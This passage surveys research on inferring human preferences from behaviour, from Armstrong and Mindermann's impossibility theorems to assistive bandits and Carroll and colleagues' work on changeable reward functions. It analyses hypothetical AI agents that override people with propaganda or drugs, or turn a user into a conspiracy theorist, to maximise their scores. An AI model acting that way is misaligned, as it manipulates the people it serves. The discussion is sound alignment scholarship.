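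Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits the diner, whatever that pair is, on its reward function produces π. A few more instructions turn π into the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. The program for the resulting pair is at most c bits longer than the program for the simplest pair, and similar steps give the same result for the other two pairs in the table.

The second result concerns the true pair, (p, R). Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

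−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A diner who wants the opposite of what the real diner wants, and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, behaves just like the real diner. Describing this reversed diner takes only a couple more minus signs, so the lengths of the two programs differ by at most c bits.

Both results are theorems, given a reasonable language. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the reversed pair were three bits longer, the true reward would start out eight times as probable as its opposite, and observing more behaviour would not change that ratio. The theorem also leaves open which of the two pairs is shorter.

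Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that any pair we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the pairs in the table. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong pairs. One of their arguments is that a reasonable pair has to specify every bias in detail. In a well-known experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to say why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pairs in the table contain no such information. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change their mind about what is rational. Finally, they note that thinkers have looked for a simple method of reading people's values from their behaviour for a very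 long time and haven't found one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. The reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest way to describe that behaviour might be to describe the biases and values that produce it. In that case the pairs in the table, which are built from the behaviour, would be slightly more complex than the true one. Disagreement between cultures suggests that behaviour alone leaves something out, but the missing part could be small. Physicists also took centuries to find simple laws that fit their observations. However, the reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

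Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make the indifferent planner less attractive, because that planner only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but one could still divide the complexity in any proportion by treating the diner as indifferent on some days of the week and greedy on the others.

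### When behaviour changes

Armstrong and Mindermann mostly discuss a policy that stays the same, but their first theorem has a direct consequence for people who change. Suppose someone follows policy π₁ for a year and then switches to π₂. By the theorem, for any reward function R, there is a planner p₁ with p₁(R) = π₁ and another planner p₂ with p₂(R) = π₂, so the switch can be described as a change in how the person pursues fixed values. It can also be described as a change in values, with a greedy planner throughout and a reward function that changes from one that rewards whatever π₁ does to one that rewards whatever π₂ does.

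On a third account, neither the planner nor the reward function changes. If the date counts as part of the situation, "follow π₁ this year and π₂ next year" is a single policy, and a single planner and reward function can produce it. Behaviour therefore cannot prove that someone's values have changed. It cannot prove that they have stayed the same either, because a person could go from (p, R) to (−p, −R) overnight and behave exactly as before.

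Less contrived planners lead to the same problem. Beliefs are part of the planner, so a good review changes the diner's planner but not the reward function, while a craving does the reverse. Choices already couldn't distinguish these two cases because they reveal only the product of probability and utility. A bet on the kitchen could distinguish them if a dollar were worth the same to the diner in both cases. But without any assumption about the planner, the bet is just one more action, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce it.

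The problem matters most when an AI system can cause the change itself. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an agent that can leave a person alone or override their behaviour, for example with propaganda or drugs, so that they pursue some new goal perfectly. Two explanations fit everything the person does. One is that the person is still rational and now has new values. The other is that their values are unchanged and the agent has forced them to act against those values.

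An agent that is nearly sure of the second explanation may still override the person. Suppose that a rational person left alone will achieve a score of 0.5 by their original values. The agent could give them an easy new goal that they would achieve completely, for a score of 1, while still scoring 0.49 by their original values. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the new goal would count as what the person really wants, overriding them has an expected score of

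0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.516,

which is more than 0.5. The agent can choose which goal to instil, so it can look for one that makes this sum as large as possible.

### Assumptions about values and mistakes

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A normative assumption defines what counts as a value or a mistake, as when we assume that a student who misses a deadline didn't want to miss it.

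An Alignment Forum post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because that helps us predict its behaviour. According to the post, we attribute preferences to people because we want to find out what would satisfy them. Even if we could predict perfectly what the student will do next term, we would still have to decide whether to help them do it.

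Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. If we could see whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's manner, we could tell which she wanted. To do that, we would need to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and this is difficult to establish for a human brain.

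Normative assumptions also determine how we explain the behaviour of the person who switched policies. The new behaviour must come from new values if we assume that the planner stayed the same, and from a new planner if we assume that the values did. To reach a conclusion that the assumption doesn't already guarantee, an observer needs to restrict planners in a way that evidence could contradict.

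### Learning the planner from data

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to assume as little as possible about the planner and learn the rest. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed pair, since a person can be equally perverse in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person chooses close to optimally.

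They tested both on simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve types also chose noisily. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers then inferred the rewards. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum real reward that someone would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards perfectly.

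On average, assuming that everyone was optimal gave 67%, and assuming the Boltzmann rule gave 80%. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards gave about 90%. Starting the network as an optimal planner and then adjusting it to fit people's behaviour gave 86%. When Shah and colleagues left out that starting point, the network had no reason to treat people as roughly competent, and the score fell to 2.6%.

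Yet this last version was better at predicting behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids correctly, against 64% for the version that started as an optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, because a model can predict what people do without containing any information about what they want. The score of 2.6% was also the same for all twelve types of simulated people, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour they were inferred from, much as with the indifferent planner.

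Shah and colleagues were also cautious about their successes. An exact planning algorithm scored 98% when inferring the rewards of an optimal demonstrator, compared with about 87% for the learned planners, and they concluded that the imprecision of neural networks outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their results support this only for people who don't choose noisily. For four of the five biased types without noise, the exact algorithm scored at least 96% even though it assumed the wrong planner. For the noisy types it scored as little as 9%, and its average over all twelve types was 72%, well below the learned planners. The researchers ran all these tests in simulation, where they knew the true rewards. With real people, someone would have to supply the known rewards or vouch for people's competence.

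Later researchers have also made stronger assumptions about the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people maximise expected utility but that attention takes effort, so they sometimes choose without knowing all the facts. If an observer sees them in several environments, linear inequalities determine whether their behaviour fits this description, much as Afriat's inequalities did for household purchases. If it fits, the inequalities give only a range of possible values for people's utilities and the effort attention takes. If it doesn't fit, the assumed planner is wrong. For people who are still learning, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* likewise infers much more from a specific model of the learner than from only assuming that they eventually choose well.

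Theorists have also worked out which reward functions remain possible when the planner is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) lists several of these papers and extends the question to an agent's model of how the world works. It examines what an AI system might do in new conditions when its past behaviour doesn't fully determine that model.

### How economists separate rewards, beliefs and patience

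Economists have dealt with a milder version of this problem since the 1980s. In dynamic discrete choice, they use sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car, to estimate what people want. Rawat and Rust show that the standard model in dynamic discrete choice is mathematically almost the same as a leading method in inverse reinforcement learning. Both assume that people plan rationally, with some random variation in their choices. The unknowns are then the rewards, the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to, and the discount factor, which measures how much they care about the future.

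Even if we assume that the planner is rational, there are far too many unknowns to infer from behaviour. With ten possible situations and two actions in each, perfect data on behaviour provide only ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. There are 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, 180 probabilities that describe the planner's beliefs about which situation will come next, and the discount factor.

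Economists usually supply the missing information with three assumptions. The first is rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the economist can estimate from records of what happened. The second is a discount factor taken from another source. The third is that the reward of one action is known in every situation. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward of giving up on a story at zero. Together these assumptions leave as many unknown rewards as choice probabilities, so the economist can solve for the rewards.

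The model will fit the data perfectly even if the third assumption is wrong, because setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that people choose it always reproduces their behaviour, whatever they want. This is close to the pair that rewards the diner for whatever they do.

The mistake shows up when circumstances change. A model of drivers might give them 5 points for taking a slip road onto a ring road and deduct 5 points when they leave the ring road. If we ignore discounting, the two cancel out and the model predicts the same routes as one without them. But if the council reroutes the slip road into the town centre, drivers in the model still get the 5 points and never lose them, so the model predicts too much traffic there. Rawat and Rust give a similar warning about self-driving cars that learn rewards in a city and then drive in the countryside. They also cite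 work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so economists don't always need to know the right one.

Observing people in different environments can help here, because the planner is known. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in each. The proof assumes that the person's rewards are the same in both. If moving to the second environment changed what they wanted, the method would combine two sets of preferences into one.

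Researchers can also infer beliefs from known rewards. In one study, economists assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning each game they serve. This let them infer what the players believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning, and they attributed poor choices of direction to distorted beliefs. The assumption is convincing because the aim of tennis is hardly in doubt, although a player might also want to save energy for a later game.

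If economists assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs always match the facts, then a smoker who cuts down while the risks of smoking stay the same can't have changed their beliefs about those risks. Unless something else in the smoker's circumstances changed, economists have to attribute the new behaviour to new tastes. This conclusion would have been wrong for many British smokers in the 1980s and 1990s, who were learning about dangers that had existed all along.

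Rawat and Rust doubt that people are as rational as these models require, noting that chess programs now beat every human player. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

### Intervening to detect a biased user

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied the narrower question of whether an AI system can tell that a user is misperceiving their own experiences. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The user starts with beliefs about these probabilities and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each round, the user draws a plausible success probability for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw.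 The AI system sees the choices but not the results.

The first kind of bias is a constant tendency to misread results. The user sees a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

In one of their simulations, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, so four options with true success rates of 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% looked to the user like options with rates of 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. An unbiased user whose options really had the second set of rates would see the same pattern of results, form the same beliefs and make each choice with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two users apart by their choices, however long the record. Several classifiers given records of up to 800 choices had an accuracy of 0.500,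 the same as guessing.

The bias can reverse the user's ranking. In another simulation, u was 0.3 and v was 0.8, so the best option looked like the worst. The choices were still indistinguishable from those of an unbiased user in a world where that option really was the worst. An assistant that saw only these choices couldn't tell whether the user was learning to pick the best option or the worst. Seeing the actual results would help, because the assistant could compare them with the user's choices.

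The second kind of bias is confirmation bias. The user always recognises a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. They can therefore get stuck on a poor option forever. In a simulation with four options, the shortfall from always choosing the best option was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

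An AI system that can interfere with the results can detect this bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row and watching how the user responds. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user sees successes and continues. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite number of failures can distinguish the two with any desired reliability. In one set of simulations, 95% accuracy took 16 rounds when the system could force the user to keep choosing the option, and 27 when the user could leave. Their formula guaranteed this accuracy only after 260 rounds. When users could leave, unbiased users experienced about 10 artificial failures instead of 16, because they soon left.

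The bias in those simulations was extreme. By the paper's formula, a user with the same starting beliefs would see about 99.97% of failures as successes. With a weaker bias, where this figure started at about 89%, the version that let users leave hadn't reached the target after 600 rounds, although the forced version still needed only about 24. When Biechy and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user, it reported only 35% of failures as successes at a similar level of confidence.

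Artificial failures don't expose every bias. If a user with the first kind of bias overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), they see each artificial failure correctly, as an unbiased user would, so the test can't tell the two apart. If v is above zero, the two users respond differently, but nobody has yet worked out how well this separates them. It is also unknown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias, since the impossibility proof covers only the first kind of bias.

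This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including one where someone makes an option fail 16 times, and still can't separate values from mistakes. Intervention works for Biechy and colleagues because they allow just two planners and assume that the user wants only success. A user who keeps choosing a failing option because they enjoy it would look just like one with confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, strategic behaviour and changing goals could also affect choices, and that their guarantees hold only within the model.

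They also say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate results. An honest alternative would be to show users a record of the option's actual results that they can check. The record would give users a reason to switch if they had been mistaking failures for successes, but not if they liked the option for itself. But a user with a strong enough confirmation bias might misread the record too.

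## Inferring the preferences of a person who is still learning them

Even people who judge their experiences accurately may take a long time to learn what they like. Until they do, their choices reflect guesses about their own tastes, and they sometimes choose something only to improve those guesses. Economists have studied this in experiments that record how much people enjoy each choice or set the value of every option in advance. Computer scientists have worked out what an observer could infer from the choices alone.

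### Fifty minutes of music

In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people, mostly university students, to choose music over 50 rounds. In each round, participants picked one of four styles, listened to a one-minute track in that style, and rated it on a ten-point scale. For 68 of them, the styles were familiar: pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues. The other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. Everyone received a recording of ten tracks they had heard, chosen in a way that favoured those they had rated highly, so they had some reason to rate honestly.

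This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". Someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs they don't know, and learns about an option only by choosing it. In the researchers' model, each person has a fixed average taste for each style, and individual tracks vary around it. The rating of a track is

taste for that track + α / (1 + n),

where n is the number of tracks in that style the person has now heard. A positive α represents satiation. For the familiar styles α averaged 1.84, so the second term adds 0.92 points to the first track and 0.17 to the tenth. People update their estimates of their own tastes by Bayes' rule, like the households in the models of brand choice. They then choose the style with the highest predicted rating, except that a random term sometimes leads them to another.

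According to the fitted model, participants did not choose the style with the highest predicted rating 61.5% of the time when the music was unfamiliar and 44.7% when it was familiar. Random choice would give 75% for unfamiliar music and 67% for familiar music. These two rates differ because the researchers merged classical music and jazz into one style for the estimates. So an observer who assumed that each choice of unfamiliar music was the person's current favourite would have been wrong more often than right.

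Lévy-Garboua and colleagues interpret these departures as sensible exploration rather than error. In support, departures were most common in the first 12 rounds, and the random term started out larger for unfamiliar music and halved about every 13 rounds. But departures remained common later, when people had little time left to use what they learned. People who explored unfamiliar music widely at the start also ended up with the same average rating as those who didn't (4.87). The random term would capture carelessness just as well as curiosity. The researchers calculated the predicted ratings from people's listening habits and earlier ratings, but asking people to predict each rating before they heard the track would have shown more directly when they knowingly chose something they expected to like less.

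Unlike supermarket records, the ratings can show changes in enjoyment. Average enjoyment of familiar music fell from 5.82 (rounds 13 to 25) to 5.47 (the second half of the session), although people were exploring less by then. In the model, such falls come from satiation, and the underlying taste stays fixed. Steadily growing fondness would also show up in the ratings, as a negative α, but a taste that drifted up and down without a trend would look like ordinary variation between tracks.

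### Tastes that stay undiscovered

Trying something new usually means giving up something familiar, so people stop before they have tried everything. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, conclude that people with fixed tastes will learn some of them and never learn others. These people's choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what they would like best.

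A shopper can always buy bread, which she knows is worth 65 to her, and she sometimes sees a fruit she has never eaten. She thinks the fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. Trying it once gives her 60 on average, which is 5 less than bread. If it is worth 70, she gains 5 each time she sees it again, so the expected gain is 2.5 for each later occasion. The fruit is worth trying only if she expects to see it more than twice again. If it is too rare for that, she will keep buying bread, even if the fruit is actually worth 70 to her.

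To an observer, her preference for bread would look perfectly stable. If a friend gave her the fruit years later, she would switch to it at once and for good, and the observer might well conclude that her taste had changed.

In an earlier paper, *Preference Discovery* (2019), the same economists report an online experiment with 646 people. Participants spent a budget on bread and on fruits with invented names over 10 or 20 rounds, and the points they earned were exchanged for money. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 that never changed. At first participants saw only a guess, equal to the true value plus a random error of up to 25 or 49 points. After they bought one unit of a fruit, the software showed them its true value.

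Participants reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. They discovered most but not all of the values, and their losses from the undiscovered ones fell and then levelled off above zero. They were less likely to try fruits that were rare, that they initially guessed had low values, or that appeared beside more attractive ones. People with smaller budgets or fewer rounds also tried fewer fruits. Over time participants became too pessimistic about the fruits, because they tried the ones they had overvalued and corrected those guesses, but did not try the ones they had undervalued.

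Because the experimenters fixed the values, none of these reversals was a change of taste. The experiment shows that learning alone can produce early instability followed by stable choices, and Delaney and colleagues are right to object when researchers take stability as proof that people know their tastes. It can't show that people's real tastes are also fixed and only need to be discovered. Participants bought the bundle with the highest expected earnings only 61% of the time, and some of their other purchases were mistakes rather than attempts to learn the values.

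### Asking people who switched

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose among money lotteries from 15 menus, and repeated every menu five times. Participants got no new information between rounds, because they saw no results until the end, when the researchers drew one decision at random and played it for real. The share of participants whose choices fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34% in the first round of 15 decisions to 57.5% in the last. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds.

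Some people had chosen differently from the same pair of lotteries in the first and last rounds. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed them the pair again and asked which lottery they preferred now, without reminding them of their earlier choices. People named their last choice in about 71% of cases and their first in 25.5%, and in 3.5% they didn't know. The researchers take this as a sign that people had been learning their preferences.

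That may be so, but a change in preferences predicts the same answer. Someone who had become more cautious during the session would also name their last choice, because the question was about the present.

Noise could also explain this, but only if it declines. If people with fixed tastes made errors equally often in both rounds, a switcher's first and last choices would be equally likely to be wrong, and the answers should split evenly. But suppose they chose wrongly 25% of the time in the first round and 12% in the last. Then the first choice is wrong and the last right in 0.25 × 0.88 = 22% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.12 × 0.75 = 9%. Among people who switched, the last choice is right in 22/31, or 71%, of cases. These people would have known their attitude to risk from the start and only become better at comparing lotteries.

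The free-choice experiments suggest that people may also have come to prefer a lottery partly because they had chosen it. Others may not have cared which lottery they got. For 46 of the 80 people whose 75 decisions all fitted one ranking, the ranking had to include ties.

Asking people whether their first choice had been a mistake would have been more informative. Someone whose taste had changed could say it was right at the time, while someone who had learned what they wanted, or had misread the lottery, would call it a mistake. The answers would still depend on how well people remembered their state of mind an hour earlier.

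### Watching a learner without seeing the rewards

An AI system that watches someone choose films usually has no ratings and no list of true values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell) examines what such an observer can still infer. In its setting, a learner picks an action in each of T rounds and sees the reward. The observer sees only the action and must keep estimating the learner's reward function, R, which never changes.

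Since nothing can be inferred without some assumption about the planner, they consider two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner. In the simplest case, where the learner faces the same options every time, regret is

T × (reward of the best action) − (total reward received).

A learner is no-regret if their total loss over T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T. For example, f(T) = √T allows a total loss of 10 in 100 rounds and 100 in 10,000 rounds, so the allowed average loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The definition doesn't specify how the learner learns, only that they eventually do well.

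The second is a Boltzmann learner, who estimates every reward and applies the Boltzmann rule to the estimates. The estimates converge to the true rewards in the sense that the sum of the largest error in each round over T rounds also grows more slowly than T. The choices remain noisy forever because the sensitivity β is constant.

The observer's estimates can be scored in several ways. Best-response distance is the reward the learner would lose, over all rounds, by always taking the action that the observer's estimate ranks highest. A second measure, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the choice probabilities implied by the estimated rewards with those implied by the true rewards. The strictest measures compare the rewards themselves, for instance by taking the largest error in any action's estimated reward. If three films are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the observer estimates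 1, 0 and 0.9, the best-response distance is zero because the estimate ranks the best film first, but the largest error is 0.9.

### What the observer can recover

An observer can easily find good actions by watching a no-regret learner and assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Following this estimate means copying the learner one round late. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 in the first round, when there is nothing to copy, and no more in later rounds than the learner loses through mistakes. The total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T), where f(T) bounds the learner's regret over T rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for learners who move between different situations, where the observer copies the learner's last action in each one.

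Copying the person's choices works, but it reveals little about what the person values. The estimated reward function is essentially the one Armstrong and Mindermann paired with a greedy planner. If the viewer's usual film is unavailable, this function doesn't help the observer decide what to suggest instead.

No method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the full reward function. A learner with two actions who always takes the first has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and also none if they are 0.5 and 0.5. The learner behaves the same way in both cases, so watching more rounds won't help the observer tell them apart. In one of the two cases, any estimate must be off by at least 0.25 for at least one action, and over T rounds the error adds up to at least 0.25 × T. The same example rules out a guarantee for the choice probabilities. This is a worst case, and a real learner who sometimes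 tried the second action might reveal more, but the no-regret condition doesn't require this.

A Boltzmann learner keeps taking every action, and takes better ones more often. The observer can therefore count how often the learner has taken each action and work backwards to the rewards. With two options, the estimated difference in reward is

(1/β) × ln(share of the first / share of the second).

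For the diner who visits the new restaurant on 73% of evenings, the shares are 73% and 27%, so the difference is about 2 if β is 0.5.

Early ignorance distorts the estimate, but less so as choices accumulate. Suppose the diner spends 100 evenings choosing evenly before learning that the new restaurant is better by 2. The difference estimated from the overall shares is 1.77 after 1,000 evenings and 1.98 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the learner's total error is of order √T, then with high probability the observer's is only slightly larger, of order √(T log T), so the observer's average error goes to zero as T grows. They prove a similar result for learners who move between situations, though there the observer recovers the long-run value of each action rather than its immediate reward.

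This guarantee requires the observer to know β, which can't be determined from the counts alone. It applies only once the learner has tried every action, which could take very long with thousands of films. It is also weaker when the learner rarely takes some action. If the learner takes an action 1% of the time, a small error in the action's estimated frequency can produce an error up to a hundred times as large in its estimated reward, before dividing by β.

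The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that an observer of a Boltzmann learner can keep the total error in choice probabilities to the order of β√(nT), where n is the number of actions, with a similar bound when situations vary. It also lists best-response distance for this learner as an open problem. Its proven results do imply a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one, so the average loss from following the estimates must also go to zero. The estimated choice probabilities converge too, for much the same reason. It remains open whether these errors shrink as fast as the conjecture predicts, regardless of how rare some actions are.

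### Assistants that let people learn

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study an observer that can also act. In each round a person asks for an option, and a robot that sees the request provides either that option or another. Only the person sees the resulting reward. A retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, describes a naive strategy that people discussed at the time for making AI systems want what humans want. The strategy was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour and train a system to maximise it. Such a record would include many choices by people who didn't yet know what they liked.

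If people know what they want and only make random slips, a robot can help them by providing whatever they have requested most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long it runs. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose a diner knows that a meal at the familiar restaurant is worth 0.6, but doesn't know that a meal at the new one is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If the diner's first meal at the new restaurant is bad, that restaurant's average so far is 0, and a diner who always picks the best average will never ask for it again. A robot that follows the most frequent request will then book the familiar restaurant forever and lose 0.2 per meal on average.

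Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this if the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far. The robot keeps booking every option, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows the most frequent request. The diner eventually eats at the new restaurant often enough to recognise that it is better, and the extra trials become so rare that their effect is negligible. The robot can give the diner this experience without ever knowing how any meal tasted.

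They also tested assistants on simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, where every reward was 0 or 1. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the person learns | Assistant has the right model of the learner | Assistant thinks the person already knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
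| Stays after a reward, otherwise switches at random | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options with uncertain rewards, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that wrongly assumed the person already knew the rewards was worse than no assistant in four of the five cases. For three of the five types, an observer who made the same assumption had a less accurate picture of the rewards after watching five choices than before.

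People who stay after a reward and otherwise switch at random learn poorly alone, because they keep abandoning good options after one unlucky result. But they are the easiest to help, since the robot can tell from each request whether the last reward was 1 or 0. It could therefore, in principle, do as well as the best possible learner who saw the rewards directly. In the simulations, the person and robot together had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

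Chan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these simulated people were modelled closely on real ones. An assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner also often did harm, so the method depends on knowing how people learn. The music experiment provides some evidence about this, but its random term leaves it unclear how much of people's behaviour was exploration.

### When the reward function changes

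All of these theorems assume that the rewards stay fixed, and that assumption can make a strong new taste look like indifference.

Suppose a learner plays action a for half of T rounds and action b for the other half. Let g be the difference between their rewards. Whichever action is worse, the learner has taken it T/2 times and lost at least g each time, so regret is at least g × T/2. If regret is also at most f(T), then

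g ≤ 2f(T)/T.

With T = 10,000 and f(T) = 100, the difference is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An observer who assumes that the regret bound holds and that the rewards are fixed must conclude that the person hardly cares which option they get.

The person may be close to indifferent, or they may have learned slowly. If b was better by 0.5 all along and they found out only after 5,000 rounds, their regret is 2,500 and the bound of 100 was wrong. Their taste may also have changed, so that a was worth 1 and b worth 0 in the first half, and the reverse in the second. In that case the person chose the better option in every round and always preferred it as strongly as the scale allows. A bound on regret measured by their tastes at the time would hold with f(T) = 0, but it would no longer limit the difference between the options.

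Counting choices leads to the same error. Suppose a Boltzmann learner with β = 0.5 values a more than b by 2 in the first half of the record, and b more than a by 2 in the second. The learner chooses a 73% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second, so the shares over the whole record are equal and the estimated difference is zero. Comparing the halves would expose the problem, because someone who was indifferent throughout would choose each option about half the time in both. It wouldn't reveal whether the person had learned something or changed. The crude observer who copies the last action does much better, since a single change of taste sets that observer back by only one extra round.

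Satiation can also look like indifference. Someone might alternate between two styles of music because they tire of each, and would dislike hearing only one. An observer who assigns each style a fixed reward would see the two as equal and miss this. An observer who knows that recent listening matters can avoid the mistake by treating what the person has recently heard as part of the situation.

Offering a small payment to go back to a would identify the person who is nearly indifferent, because someone who had learned that b was better, or had come to prefer it, would want much more. To tell learning from a change in taste, the observer could ask for a rating after each round, as in the music experiment, and have the person try a again at the end. If they enjoy a as much as they used to, they have probably learned something about b. If they enjoy it less, even after a long break, their taste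 for it has probably changed, although some people might rate it lower only because they now know how good b is.

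## AI alignment targets that refer to changing preferences

An observer who misreads a change of taste misjudges what someone wants. An AI system that acts on its estimate of a person's preferences can also change them, so its designers have to decide which of the person's successive preferences it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible answers and finds a problem with each. Many of these problems depend on whether the person has learned something or acquired a new taste, a distinction the paper's model deliberately leaves out.

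### A reward function that the AI can change

In the model, the world is in some state s and the person is in some "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects how they would judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI takes an action a, it can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

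T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ and θ′ are the next states. Any of the reward functions can score any step. Yesterday's dinner, for example, has one score by yesterday's reward function and perhaps another by today's.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how the person currently evaluates the AI's actions. It therefore includes any beliefs and biases that the method fails to separate from preferences. Existing methods don't separate them, and might infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change of reward function, and they think it is important to model beliefs separately. They use this definition for a practical reason, which is that they doubt anyone can separate beliefs from preferences completely. Doing so would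 require either a correct model of human error, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour, or answers from an ideally informed version of the person, whom nobody can consult.

### Bob and Tom

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his ordinary state, or stays in it. His scores are:

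| | AI shows the content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his ordinary state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 = 20, and showing him the content earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, and showing him the content earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist if there are three or more steps.

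A defender of this objective could say that the AI should do it if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes a common scale for Bob before and after the change. (The bet on the restaurant's kitchen needed a similar assumption about the value of a dollar.) If Bob knew how the AI would use his scores, he could also exaggerate them. He could change −100 to −1,000 to protect himself, and as a conspiracy theorist he could raise his later scores in response.

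Suppose a man called Tom believes that a vaccination programme is a cover for surveillance. The AI can show him sound evidence that it isn't. Tom hates being contradicted, so he scores being shown the evidence at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he has seen it, he is glad, and he scores the AI continuing to send him accurate reports at 100 and stopping at −100. If it stops, his friends soon talk him back into the theory.

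Tom's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change him in the same way. But most of us would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and would think it at least acceptable to show Tom the evidence. No objective that uses only the numbers can give both results. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, whose numbers also match Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents until she has started and then welcomes. They conclude that the model's structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

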